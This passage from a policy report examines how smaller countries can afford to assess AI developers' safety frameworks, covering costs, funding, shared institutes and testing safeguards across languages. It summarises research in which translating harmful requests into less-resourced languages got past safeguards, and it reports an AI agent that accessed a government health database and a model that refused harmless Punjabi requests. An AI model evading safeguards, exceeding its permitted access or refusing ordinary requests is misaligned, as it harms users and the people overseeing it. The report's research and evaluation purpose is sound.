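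## How smaller and lower-resourced countries can obtain and fund assessments

METR can raise tens of millions of dollars from donors. Most governments have far less to spend on assessing AI, although they use the same foreign models. Suppose the health ministry of a country with 15 million people wants an AI assistant, built on an American developer's model, that answers patients' questions and updates their records. The ministry can test much of what it cares about, such as whether the assistant gives good advice about a child's fever. But those tests won't show whether the developer would notice if the model began to act outside its instructions, or what the developer would then do. To judge that, the ministry has to rely on the developer's safety framework and on anyone who has checked it.

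Some decisions depend on the framework much more than others:

| Decision | What depends on the developer's framework | What the country needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a chatbot for office work | Fairly little | Which version it will get, and whether the developer will announce changes |
| Let an AI agent change health or tax records | How the developer monitors its agents and responds to incidents | Whether the monitoring works, and whether it covers this product |
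| License a model for sale to the public | Whether safeguards against biological and cyber misuse are strong enough | Whether an outsider tested the version and languages on sale |
| Allow public services to use a model whose weights anyone can download | Whether the developer looked for dangerous abilities before release | What the model can do once a user removes its safeguards |

A developer can also affect a country that buys nothing from it. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Refusing to buy OpenAI's products would not have prevented this access. Purchases matter mainly because they give a small country most of its bargaining power.

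Before it signs a contract, the ministry should know which versions of the model and framework an assessor has examined, what the assessor saw, and whether the assistant will run on the same model with the same safeguards. The contract should require the developer to report changes and serious incidents, and let the ministry suspend the assistant without penalty. The government doesn't need a laboratory to write these terms, but it does need someone who knows to ask for them.

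### Four routes to an assessment

The first two costs below are based on an assumed $60,000 a year for each trained official, including overheads. The other two are based on the earlier budgets for a review team and a testing laboratory, both at American salaries.

| Route | Yearly cost | Leverage over developers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small national team that reads and questions others' assessments | $300,000 for four people, travel and legal advice | It can advise against a purchase or ask for contract terms | Nobody has published what it needs to read |
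| Reliance on a trusted foreign body | $120,000 for two people | Whatever the foreign body has | The foreign body loses access or cannot share what it finds |
| Regional or shared institute | $2.8 million, or $140,000 each for 20 countries | The members' combined purchases, if they act together | Members disagree or stop paying |
| Full national institute | About $17 million | Its own test results, and the law if there is one | Developers refuse access, or staff leave for better pay |

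A small national team would keep dated copies of the frameworks its government depends on, read published assessments, send questions to developers and turn the answers into contract terms. It would not need to rescore every framework. Some training for this already exists. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief by Dias, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes courses that AI Safety Asia ran for Indonesian officials, lasting two days for directors and four for officials who implement policy. Four days is enough to learn which questions to ask, but not to judge a biological trial. The team's main weakness is that it can read only what others publish. It would find plenty about Anthropic and very little about most other developers, and a developer could ignore its questions unless a purchase depended on the answers.

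A shared institute could do compliance reviews and examine risk reports itself. Its members would also matter more to developers. Dias reports that India accounts for 16% of visitors to ChatGPT and Brazil for 5.8%, behind only the United States. A country with 0.3% has little influence alone, but twenty such countries would together have 6%, slightly more than Brazil. This would work only if they bought on the same terms, for example by putting an identical access clause in every government contract. Medicines regulators in Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia have worked in a similar way since 2013, assessing applications jointly before each country makes its own decision.

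Most countries cannot afford a full national institute. India and Brazil initially allocated roughly $2 million and $7 million to AI trust and safety, according to Dias, well below the cost of the laboratory. (Dias puts the 2025 institute budgets at $82 million in the United States, $65 million in Britain, $51 million in the EU and $36.5 million in Canada. The American figure is hard to reconcile with the $10 million a year that CAISI received, so it may cover more than the institute.) Paying local salaries would lower the cost but make it easier for foreign employers to hire the staff away. Dias describes a persistent brain drain of this kind.

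Money wouldn't guarantee access either. Outside the United States, only Britain's institute got to test Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, and a new institute in a smaller market would probably wait longer. Dias explains that American privacy law also bars companies from giving foreign authorities the content of users' messages, even anonymised, unless the authorities' country has a suitable agreement with the United States. An institute that wants to study how people in its own country misuse a chatbot might therefore need such an agreement first.

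A government could try to compel access by law, as the EU has. But the EU's rules drew threats of tariffs, and Dias thinks developing countries could face similar threats with less ability to withstand them, particularly if they depend on foreign aid. Requiring access as a condition of a government purchasing contract seems less provocative, since any large customer might ask for it.

The health ministry's best first step is to hire two to four people who can read assessments critically. Without them, relying on others' assessments is little more than blind trust, and a shared institute needs someone in each member government who can use its findings. A full national institute makes sense only for a few countries with large markets, such as India and Brazil, or with unusually many specialists.

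### What medicines regulators do

Small medicines regulators have faced the same problem for decades. Few can inspect a factory on another continent or recheck a clinical trial, so they use the work of regulators that can. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls this reliance, meaning that an authority gives significant weight to another body's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. For instance, it can accept a foreign finding that a vaccine works and still reject the vaccine because rural clinics can't keep it cold enough.

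Since 2001, WHO has also assessed medicines itself through its prequalification programme, which began mainly with treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. WHO's assessors review the manufacturer's data and inspect its factories, and WHO then lists the products that meet its standards. United Nations agencies and other large buyers use the list to decide what to purchase, so manufacturers have a strong financial reason to cooperate. WHO can also remove products from the list, as it did in 2004 with several HIV medicines after inspections found problems in the studies meant to show that they matched the original drugs.

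If the manufacturer consents, a small regulator can get WHO's full assessment and inspection reports on an approved product in confidence. The regulator then aims to decide within 90 days whether to approve the product. The manufacturer confirms that it will supply the same product that WHO assessed.

Countries could ask AI developers for something similar. A developer would allow the assessor's full report to be shared with named authorities, confirm that the local product has the same model and safeguards that were assessed, and report any later change. This would have mattered for METR and Redwood's review of how OpenAI monitors its agents, because a ministry about to give an OpenAI agent access to its health records would need the full 61-page report, not the public summary.

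However, the approach used for medicines fails for AI in several respects. First, a developer can change a model or its filters overnight, whereas a tablet made to the same recipe stays the same for years. Even when developers announce new models, a 90-day review may be too slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an authority that began a 90-day review of GPT-5.6 in July would have reached its decision after the next model was out.

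A country may also have no assessment to rely on. A manufacturer can't normally sell a new drug in the United States or Europe until a regulator has examined its data, whereas an AI developer can release a model in most of the world without showing an outsider anything. Medicines regulators also have agreed standards for factories and trials, so one authority knows roughly what another's approval means. AI assessors have no such standards, so a ministry that reads "very low risk" in one report and "High capability" in another can't compare them without studying both methods.

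The bodies with the best information may be the least able to share it. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that findings about a model can be commercially sensitive or affect national security, and that institutes have different legal mandates. The EU's AI Office can demand documents that few other authorities can, but it can't simply forward them to a ministry in another region. Political decisions can also cut off access, as would have happened to any country relying on CAISI's assessments when the American administration ended their publication.

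AI also has no equivalent of the agencies that buy from WHO's list. If the main funders of public services in poorer countries agreed to pay only for AI products that a third party had assessed, developers would have a similar reason to cooperate, but no such agreement is known.

The most basic difference is that a country may still be harmed by a dangerous model it has refused, whereas refusing a dangerous medicine protects its patients. If a model helps someone abroad release a pathogen, the outbreak can still cross the border. A relying country therefore has an interest in the quality of the foreign assessment even if it doesn't buy the model.

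Other countries can still use some findings. A framework's text is the same everywhere, and a finding that a company broke a commitment in March remains true after the next release. Countries can rely on compliance reviews and on the scores given to published frameworks with more confidence than on model evaluations, if they check the version and date.

### What already exists

Dias's brief is the fullest guide for a developing country that wants to build its own capacity. It draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and recommends five strategies: choosing what to assess by studying national risks, choosing suitable methods, building skills and infrastructure, setting criteria through laws or standards, and cooperating with other countries. Because it covers the trustworthiness of AI in general, much of it concerns bias, privacy and the quality of particular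 products rather than catastrophic risk.

Dias suggests that countries that struggle to test AI systems directly could prioritise checking organisations' practices and the expertise of their assessors. This approach suits safety frameworks because a small team can check a company's commitments from documents. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, could supply some evidence about a developer's procedures, but it wouldn't show that a capability threshold was low enough.

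The five strategies are less helpful on what to do first. A country with four officials can't study every national risk, write standards and train a profession at the same time. Many of Dias's interviewees saw the shortage of computing as a major obstacle, and it is one for large-scale testing. But some tests seem affordable, judging by an example Dias gives. Stanford's HELM project, which compared 30 models in 42 scenarios, spent $38,001 on access to closed models and used about 19,500 hours of specialised processors on the open ones. The $38,001 is less than the cost of one official in the example above. However, HELM doesn't measure whether a model can help build a weapon, and tests of that kind need experts far more than processors.

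The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Its founding partners are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the network's first year: tests in several languages, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and an evaluation of AI tools for health workers.

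None of these projects assesses developers' safety frameworks, but the purchasing guidelines could matter most to the invented ministry. At the launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A government that refused to buy from developers that hide their test results would impose a small penalty on them. The network could write standard contract terms once for dozens of governments that lack the lawyers to write their own.

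The network consists of research and civil society organisations and can't compel a developer to do anything. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that organisations close to where people use AI can find harms that laboratories miss. This is plausible for a health chatbot that misleads patients, but less plausible for hidden misalignment or biological misuse, where the developer holds the evidence. Digital Watch reports that Microsoft promised infrastructure investment and data. This support is welcome but would create a conflict of interest if the network later assessed Microsoft's models. The network's staff size and the amount of money it has received are not established.

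Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras also noted that several similar networks were starting at once, and asked them to coordinate rather than compete. Small countries have good reason to want this coordination, because officials who attend several networks' meetings have little time to read assessments.

The international network of government AI institutes has better access to developers, but few of its members are poorer countries. Ten countries and the EU announced it at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to share what they learn about models' abilities and risks. According to Dias, Kenya was the only developing country in the network as of February 2026, although India and China also have AI safety institutes or agencies. Dias also cites a 2024 UN survey that found 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

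Each member institute pays for its own work, and the network has no known shared budget or staff of assessors. Members, including Kenya, have tested models together in several languages, but it is unclear whether membership has given Kenya any confidential findings about frontier models. If it hasn't, joining would give other small countries contacts and methods but little evidence for their own decisions. *AI Safety Institutes* suggested that richer members could share tools with poorer countries and lend them experts. Sending officials from poorer countries to work at richer members' institutes might be even more useful. An official who spent six months at the British institute would learn how a frontier evaluation works and whom to call about the next one. The home government would need to offer a good enough job to bring that official back.

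### Money promised and money paid

The best-known funding proposal is a Global Fund for AI. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help the countries with the least AI capacity acquire a minimum of skills, computing, data and models, and a national strategy. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients and others would guide the fund, and independent technical panels would assess its investments. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions.

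An announcement of billions can easily give the impression that money is available:

| Source | Promised | Known to be paid |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion proposed; no pledges known | Nothing |
| African AI fund | $60 billion announced in 2025; no pledges known | Nothing |
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund, for all its work | $8.6 million committed by March 2026 | Not established |
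| Google, for Africa's digital economy | $1 billion over five years | Some, including on training; the total is not established |
| India's and Brazil's own allocations | About $2 million and $7 million | Not established |

None of the first four sums is known to include money for assessing developers' frameworks. The United Nations cautions that donors and governments have announced several AI funds without saying clearly where the money will come from.

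The UN's own proposal for a fund has moved slowly. Its progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, lists the financing report as submitted. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then said in a speech published by the UN that he would soon begin consultations on establishing the fund. In February 2026 he called for a $3 billion fund (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits*, 2026). Dias describes the UN as "launching" the fund, which seems premature, since there is no sign that it has opened or received money.

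The politics have since become less favourable. In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). In January 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed that the dialogue produce a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and another on capacity and access. Shared evaluation rules would help small countries compare foreign assessments. But in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

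A large fund would need support from some of the governments that objected to a UN draft resolution on AI governance. A UN committee approved the draft on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from both the United States and the EU. The draft concerned the UN's role in AI discussions, so governments that opposed it might still support a fund. The UN can't easily pay for one itself because it is already cutting staff to cope with its financial difficulties, according to United Nations University.

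The Digital Cooperation Fund has money, but countries can't currently use it to hire assessors. Its AI programme supported the negotiations that led to the panel and the dialogue. The programme now seeks contributions to fund the panel's work and help delegates from developing countries attend meetings. The fund's entire $8.6 million would pay for the shared review team for about three years.

If the Global Fund for AI opens, countries should ask it to make assessment an eligible expense. The proposal doesn't list assessment among the basic capacities, though Dias argues that it should be a core part of them. A review team costing $2.8 million a year would cost $11.2 million over four years, or about 1.1% of the smallest fund proposed.

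Development banks mostly make loans, and an assessment team has no income to repay one. But a bank that lends $30 million for digital health services could set aside 1%, or $300,000, to assess the AI in them, which would pay for the small national team for a year. Lenders already require environmental assessments for many projects.

Aid agencies can pay for training and secondments, which are often what a small team needs, but the evidence that such training works is weak. According to the UN report, over 87% of graduates of a German programme for policymakers "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". The report doesn't explain how one official implements a national strategy, and several graduates from the same country could have counted the same strategy. A better measure would be whether officials later changed a contract or challenged a developer's claim.

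Charities can fund a new assessment team but may not fund it for long. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) describes a white paper in which the Emirates Foundation and others name independent evaluation as a good use of philanthropy. According to the paper, most grants last one to three years, while institutions take a decade to build. A founding grant should therefore come with a date by which governments take over the cost.

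Developers could pay through a levy. If five companies each paid $9.5 million, the smallest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, 6% of the total would fund the shared team. In the UN report's preferred version, technology platforms would voluntarily donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. On $500 billion of transactions, that would raise $50 million to $250 million. The report cites the precedent of a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health organisation. But the charge was a tax in the countries that adopted it, so its success is weak evidence that companies would donate.

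Two of the UN's more elaborate funding ideas, bonds and debt swaps, suit assessment less well. Bonds would let a fund spend donors' future payments immediately, as the vaccine alliance Gavi did when it nearly doubled its funding in its first five years. This helps when spending early saves lives or builds something lasting, but an assessment team's main expense is salaries, which recur every year. Under a debt swap, a creditor cancels debt if the country spends an equivalent sum on AI capacity. A swap could free local money for a national team, but negotiating one solely for $300,000 a year would hardly be worth the effort.

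Developers and cloud companies may offer computing or expertise instead of cash. The UN report describes how companies might supply these at cost, or for less than the market price, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". This bargain may be fair for a university course but is a bad one for an assessor, because the company would be helping the body that advises governments whether to buy its products. A shared team should accept donated computing only through a pool that no single developer controls. But only a developer can provide access to its own models and records, and it should do so without asking for market access in return.

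### Twenty countries share a team

Suppose twenty countries decide to share a review team that costs $2.8 million a year. Two have a national income of $400 billion each, six have $80 billion and twelve have $10 billion, for a total of $1.4 trillion. If they pay in proportion to income, each country pays

$2.8 million ÷ 1,400 = $2,000 for every $1 billion of national income

| Countries | Equal share, each | Share by income, each | Votes together if votes follow income payments | Votes together if each country has one |
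|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 large | $140,000 | $800,000 | 57% | 10% |
| 6 middle | $140,000 | $160,000 | 34% | 30% |
| 12 small | $140,000 | $20,000 | 9% | 60% |

Equal shares are simple and give every country the same say however votes are counted. But a $140,000 share takes up 40 times as much of a small country's income as of a large one's. It is also more than the cost of two local officials, so a small country might dismiss the officials who could read the shared team's reports in order to pay for the team. If countries paid according to income, a small country could join and keep two officials for $140,000 in total.

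It is harder to settle who decides what the team does. At the pace assumed earlier, the team could complete three compliance reviews and four risk-report reviews a year, too few for each of the twenty countries to choose one. If votes are weighted by payments, which are based on income, the two large countries can together outvote the rest. If both host data centres for the same developer and want to avoid annoying it, they could block a review of it every year, even if the other eighteen countries all wanted one.

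If each country has one vote, the twelve small countries can decide everything while paying 9% of the cost. They might choose to assess only developers whose products the large countries don't use, which would give the large countries a good reason to leave. If one left, the others would have to pay 40% more to keep the team. Each small country would then pay $28,000. The remaining large country would pay $1.12 million, and might leave too.

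Requiring every proposal to have the support of at least eleven countries that together pay more than half the budget would prevent the worst of this. It would stop the small countries from directing the large ones' money and the large ones from imposing a choice on everyone else. But the two large countries, which pay 57% of the budget, could still block any proposal by voting together.

Capping each payment at 20% of the budget, or $560,000, would remove that veto. The large countries would then pay 40% between them. Each small country would pay $28,000 and each middle one $224,000. If all eighteen of these countries agreed, they could pass a proposal over the large countries' objections. The cap makes the poorer members pay more, but it limits the funding lost if a large country leaves. A multi-year commitment and a reserve of six months' costs, or $1.4 million, would give the team time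 to replace a large country that left.

Countries should vote only on which reviews the team carries out and on its budget. If they could vote on findings, a developer could get a bad result softened by persuading just a few governments. The team should publish what it finds under rules agreed in advance, and each country should then decide for itself whether to buy.

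## Fairness between countries, languages and developers

The twenty countries that share a review team could agree on what each pays and how they vote, and still have grounds for complaint. The frameworks the team reviews may leave out the harms their citizens face most often, the safeguards may be untested in their languages, and the most useful findings may be confidential.

People can mean different things when they call these problems unfair. Results are fair if an assessment protects people about equally well, whatever their country or language. People have a fair say if those who bear a risk help decide what assessors look for. Costs are fair if nobody pays far out of proportion to their means or to the risk they create.

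### Whose harms count

Most frameworks focus on catastrophic harms, but many governments have other priorities. According to Dias, one of the most common AI risks in Southeast Asia is fraud by criminal groups, while Pacific island nations worry about AI's environmental impact and its treatment of indigenous languages and data. Digital Watch reports that Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wants AI safety to cover environmental harm, bias and misinformation.

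These harms are already happening, and some are severe. Dias writes that hate speech and disinformation spread with AI have fuelled persecution and armed conflict in countries including Myanmar and Ethiopia. Assessors can also overlook harms that are rare where they live. A widely used test of bias covers race, religion and disability but not caste, so evaluators in India had to adapt it or write their own.

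The harms an assessment covers can change which company looks safer. The Future of Life Institute grades present harms separately, using indicators such as safety benchmarks, user privacy and responses to incidents. In its July 2026 index, Meta received a C- for its safety framework and a D- for present harms. Alibaba Cloud, which has no framework, received a D- for frameworks and a C- for present harms. A ministry choosing between the two companies' models would rank them in opposite order depending on which grade it used.

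The best argument for concentrating on catastrophes is that they cross borders. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and other youth advocates in nine countries, compares weak regulation in one region to a hole in a bucket. An engineered disease would probably do the most damage where hospitals are scarce, so poorer countries have at least as much reason as rich ones to want good safeguards against it.

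In the earlier example, the health ministry of a country of 15 million people wants an AI assistant. Suppose the assistant's mistakes would cause 20 deaths a year, and a pandemic started with AI's help would kill one person in 500, or 30,000 people. If the yearly chance of such a pandemic is 1 in 1,000, it would cause an average of 30 deaths a year, more than the assistant. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the average would be three. Nobody knows the chance well enough to say which harm deserves more attention.

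It is clearer who can prevent each harm, since the ministry can test medical advice itself but can't test a developer's safeguards against biological weapons. This is a good reason for frameworks to keep focusing on catastrophes, but a weaker reason to leave out fraud, since developers can often see and block misuse that a national government can't.

Measuring damage in dollars favours rich countries, even within catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois count property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion. In a country with a national income of $10 billion, a cyberattack that destroyed $500 million of property would cost 5% of a year's income, but it would not count unless it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The $100 billion threshold that Alaga and colleagues use equals ten years of that country's income. Developers could fix this by also counting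 damage above, say, 2% of any country's annual income.

Assessors should report catastrophic and present harms separately, so that each government can decide how to weigh them. A shared team could let its members choose five of its seven yearly reviews and reserve the other two for risks that cross borders. Otherwise each member might vote for its own urgent problems and leave the common ones to the others.

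### Do safeguards work in other languages?

Early tests suggested that AI models' safeguards often failed in less-resourced languages (those with little text for training AI). *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites an experiment on GPT-4 in which translating harmful requests into these languages got past the safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. GPT-4 dates from 2023, however, and the newer evidence is much more mixed.

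The broadest government test of AI models across languages is a joint exercise led by Singapore. Public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, February 2025) announced the exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

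The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricks for getting past safeguards). The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts in all, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. An AI model judged every answer, and human annotators then checked its judgements.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Average results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15%. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of language. Against jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, however, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time, well below its average. On privacy, results in English were worse than in several other languages.

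The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. A developer that relies only on an AI judge could therefore overestimate its safeguards in languages its staff can't read.

The exercise used one run per language and few annotators, and it didn't cover biological weapons. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, avoided the single-run problem by asking each question ten times. They collected 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 configurations of closed models (each configuration is one model at one randomness setting).

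In 22 of the 61 configurations, the safeguards failed most often in English. Sixteen of these were versions of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages, but this explained very little of the difference. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the older research would predict. Models were also less consistent in less-resourced languages, so an assessor who asks each question only once in those languages can easily be misled.

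*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English and Korean on the kinds of risk that frameworks cover. It has 1,235 tasks, 496 of them new and 739 adapted from an earlier test, all prepared in both languages. Of these, 389 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. Models generally gave less harmful help in Korean. When the researchers asked directly, without jailbreaking tricks, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were safer in English. Korean has far more written material than most languages, so these results may not apply to languages with less, such as Yoruba or Telugu.

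The most recent evidence comes from Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, who tested models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. An AI system wrote harmful and harmless requests about the same local situations, and three native speakers labelled each request. Another AI model then scored the answers from 0 to 100:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages |
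|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 |

The gap between English and the African languages was about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The judge could have favoured the top-scoring model because OpenAI made both, though Azime and colleagues had people check a sample of the scores. The gap may affect poorer countries most, because small open models are cheap to adapt and run.

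Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answers were incomplete or made little sense. A test that treats every unhelpful answer as a refusal would count such a model's poor answers as evidence of safety. If the model's Hausa then improved, its safeguards could appear to get worse.

Safeguards can also be too strict. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of models in South Asian languages, a Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi. If a model refuses a Punjabi speaker's question about a fever, that patient gets worse service than an English speaker who gets an answer.

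Some alarming results are weakly supported. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language. The test had 14 prompts per language, so a 95% confidence interval for the Igala figure runs from about 16% to 61%. The English requests were also blunt, while those in other languages were framed as stories or cultural research, and the scoring program searched for English refusal phrases. The gap may be real, but this test can't show how large it is.

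Together, the newer tests suggest that the language gap is now small for at least some leading closed models and often large for small open ones. They provide little evidence about expert help with weapons in less-resourced languages.

### What frameworks could require

It is unclear whether any of the twelve published frameworks requires a developer to test its safeguards in less-resourced languages. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, major AI companies agreed to develop multilingual performance benchmarks, according to Digital Watch. But a performance benchmark could measure how well a model answers questions in Swahili without testing whether it refuses requests in that language for help making a weapon.

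Developers have a good reason to object to a broad duty to test in many languages. Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages, and Masakhane, a group that develops language technology for the continent, is working on 50 of them. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked at the summit how anyone could sustain careful local testing across thousands of languages. Biological tests would be harder still, because few biologists are fluent in languages such as Igala.

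However, testing a few dozen languages for ordinary misuse would be affordable. If three native speakers each spent three minutes on each of 1,000 answers, the work would take 150 hours per language and cost $4,500 at an assumed $30 an hour. Fifty languages would cost $225,000, about 1.3% of the budget for the testing laboratory described earlier.

English speakers would benefit from these tests too, because an attacker can choose the language. The imaginary developer in the first section promised to stop 95% of misuse attempts, which was just enough for a model that triples an attacker's chance of success. If the safeguards stop only 85% of attempts in Swahili, and attackers translate their requests, the added risk becomes

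1/10,000 × (3 − 1) × 0.15 = 3 in 100,000

This is three times the developer's stated tolerance. The safeguard target should therefore apply to the weakest language tested, not to an average.

An auditable requirement could cover every language used by more than 1% of the model's users, plus five less-resourced languages that an outsider picks at random before each major release. Native speakers would check a sample of answers, and the developer would report refusals, nonsense and harmful help separately. The choice would be random because a developer that knew the languages in advance could strengthen its safeguards only in those.

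### Who judges and who sees the results

Most of the prominent assessors work in rich countries. METR is American, SaferAI is French, and one of the largest government laboratories is British. Six of the seven experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel have posts at universities or institutes in the United States, Canada, Britain or China, and the seventh leads Encode, a youth advocacy group. None of the seven is listed with an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

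For much of the work, it doesn't matter where assessors live. A trial with too few volunteers is inconclusive in any country, and specialists tend to gather near the developers they study. But an assessor's background can affect judgements about what is harmful or acceptable. In the Singapore-led exercise, Canadian reviewers found that one prompt meant to test for copyright violations was useless, because the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada.

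Chinese developers could make a similar complaint about how outsiders judge them. The Future of Life Institute attributes its grades for several of them largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to their own safety leadership. A company bound by state rules may see little need for a voluntary framework. It should get credit for any safeguard the rules require, but outsiders still need a public document to know what it would do about dangers the rules don't mention.

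Access to evidence is even less equal. Few governments can read unredacted frameworks or test restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Thigo described two countries and a few companies as "the global north of artificial intelligence."

Security is a serious reason to restrict access. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software, sometimes for less than $50 a run, and wrote programs to exploit them. Details of these weaknesses would be very useful to criminals. If each government that received them had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others, the risk of a leak that year would be about 5% with five governments and 85% with 190.

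A hospital in a country without access may run the same software as hospitals in countries with it, and remains exposed to attack even if its government wasn't told of the risk. Decisions made elsewhere can also affect such a country without warning. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A foreign ministry that had built a service on the model would have had no part in the decision and probably no access to the evidence for it.

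Much of what countries need would be of little use to an attacker:

| Information | Danger if it leaks | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer followed its framework; what the assessor could not see | Low | Everyone |
| Which products or languages have weak safeguards, and how users can protect themselves | Moderate until the developer fixes the problem | Affected governments at once, the public after the fix |
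| Full report without instructions for an attack | Moderate | Any authority that meets a published security standard |
| Working attacks, details of weapons, model weights | Very high | The few people who must repair or verify something |

A published security standard would be fairer than a list of friendly governments, because any country could try to meet it, though some would fail. A few governments might want the information in order to spy on their own citizens, so the standard should cover how they use it as well as how they store it. Poorer countries could qualify together through a shared institute with one secure room.

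Podar and colleagues add that countries may resist international rules they had no part in writing. This is a practical reason to include those countries, since a developer could move its riskiest work to one that had rejected the rules. Giving them a say over what assessors examine carries almost no security risk and could begin before anyone agrees on access to confidential results.

### What assessment costs a small developer

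Reviewing a small company's compliance takes about as much work as reviewing a large one's. At the rates assumed earlier, a review by five people over eight weeks costs about $320,000. That is 0.06% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 6.4% for one that earns $5 million. If the smaller company pays its engineers $60,000 a year, the review costs about as much as employing five engineers for a year.

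Developers outside rich countries may also have to satisfy foreign rules. Dias quotes a practitioner who says that the companies in the Global South that pay for assessments are mainly those with international clients, because of laws such as the EU AI Act. Strict professional standards could add to the burden on these developers by excluding local assessors who lack internationally recognised credentials, leaving only expensive foreign ones.

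Revenue thresholds, such as the $500 million in the American state laws, are a simple and predictable way to protect small companies. Without them, a new company with an ordinary model would pay a lot to prove that it poses little risk. Assessment could then become another advantage for the largest developers, who can spread the cost over millions of customers.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, and not a very good measure of ability to pay. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $10 million in sales could afford to train a very capable model and still fall far below the revenue threshold. A small company could also remove the safeguards from a capable open model and publish the result, which nobody could recall once people had copied it.

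A better system would set the amount of assessment by a model's abilities and charge developers according to their means. Every developer above a modest computing threshold would submit new models for a short automated test before release. At the laboratory's assumed prices, the runs would cost about $20,000 per model. If a model showed signs of dangerous ability, specialists would examine it in depth. This would add about $330,000 for longer tests and outside experts, not counting the laboratory's own staff. Large developers would pay for their own tests, and a levy on them would pay for small developers' tests.

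If 50 small developers each submitted one model a year and five of the models needed the longer examination, the levy would have to raise

50 × $20,000 + 5 × $330,000 = $2.65 million

plus staff. Large developers might object to paying for their competitors' tests, but they also suffer if a small company's model causes a disaster and governments respond by restricting everyone.

Graduated duties would still let some dangerous models through, because the short test can miss a dangerous ability and a developer could train a model just below the computing threshold. The laboratory's in-depth spot checks should therefore cover some exempt models too, including adapted versions of open models.

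Exempting developers by country would be riskier. Podar and colleagues recall that companies in rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weaker laws until governments agreed on the Basel Convention. If a country's developers were fully exempt from assessment, foreign companies would have a reason to open a subsidiary there.

### When results, say and cost conflict

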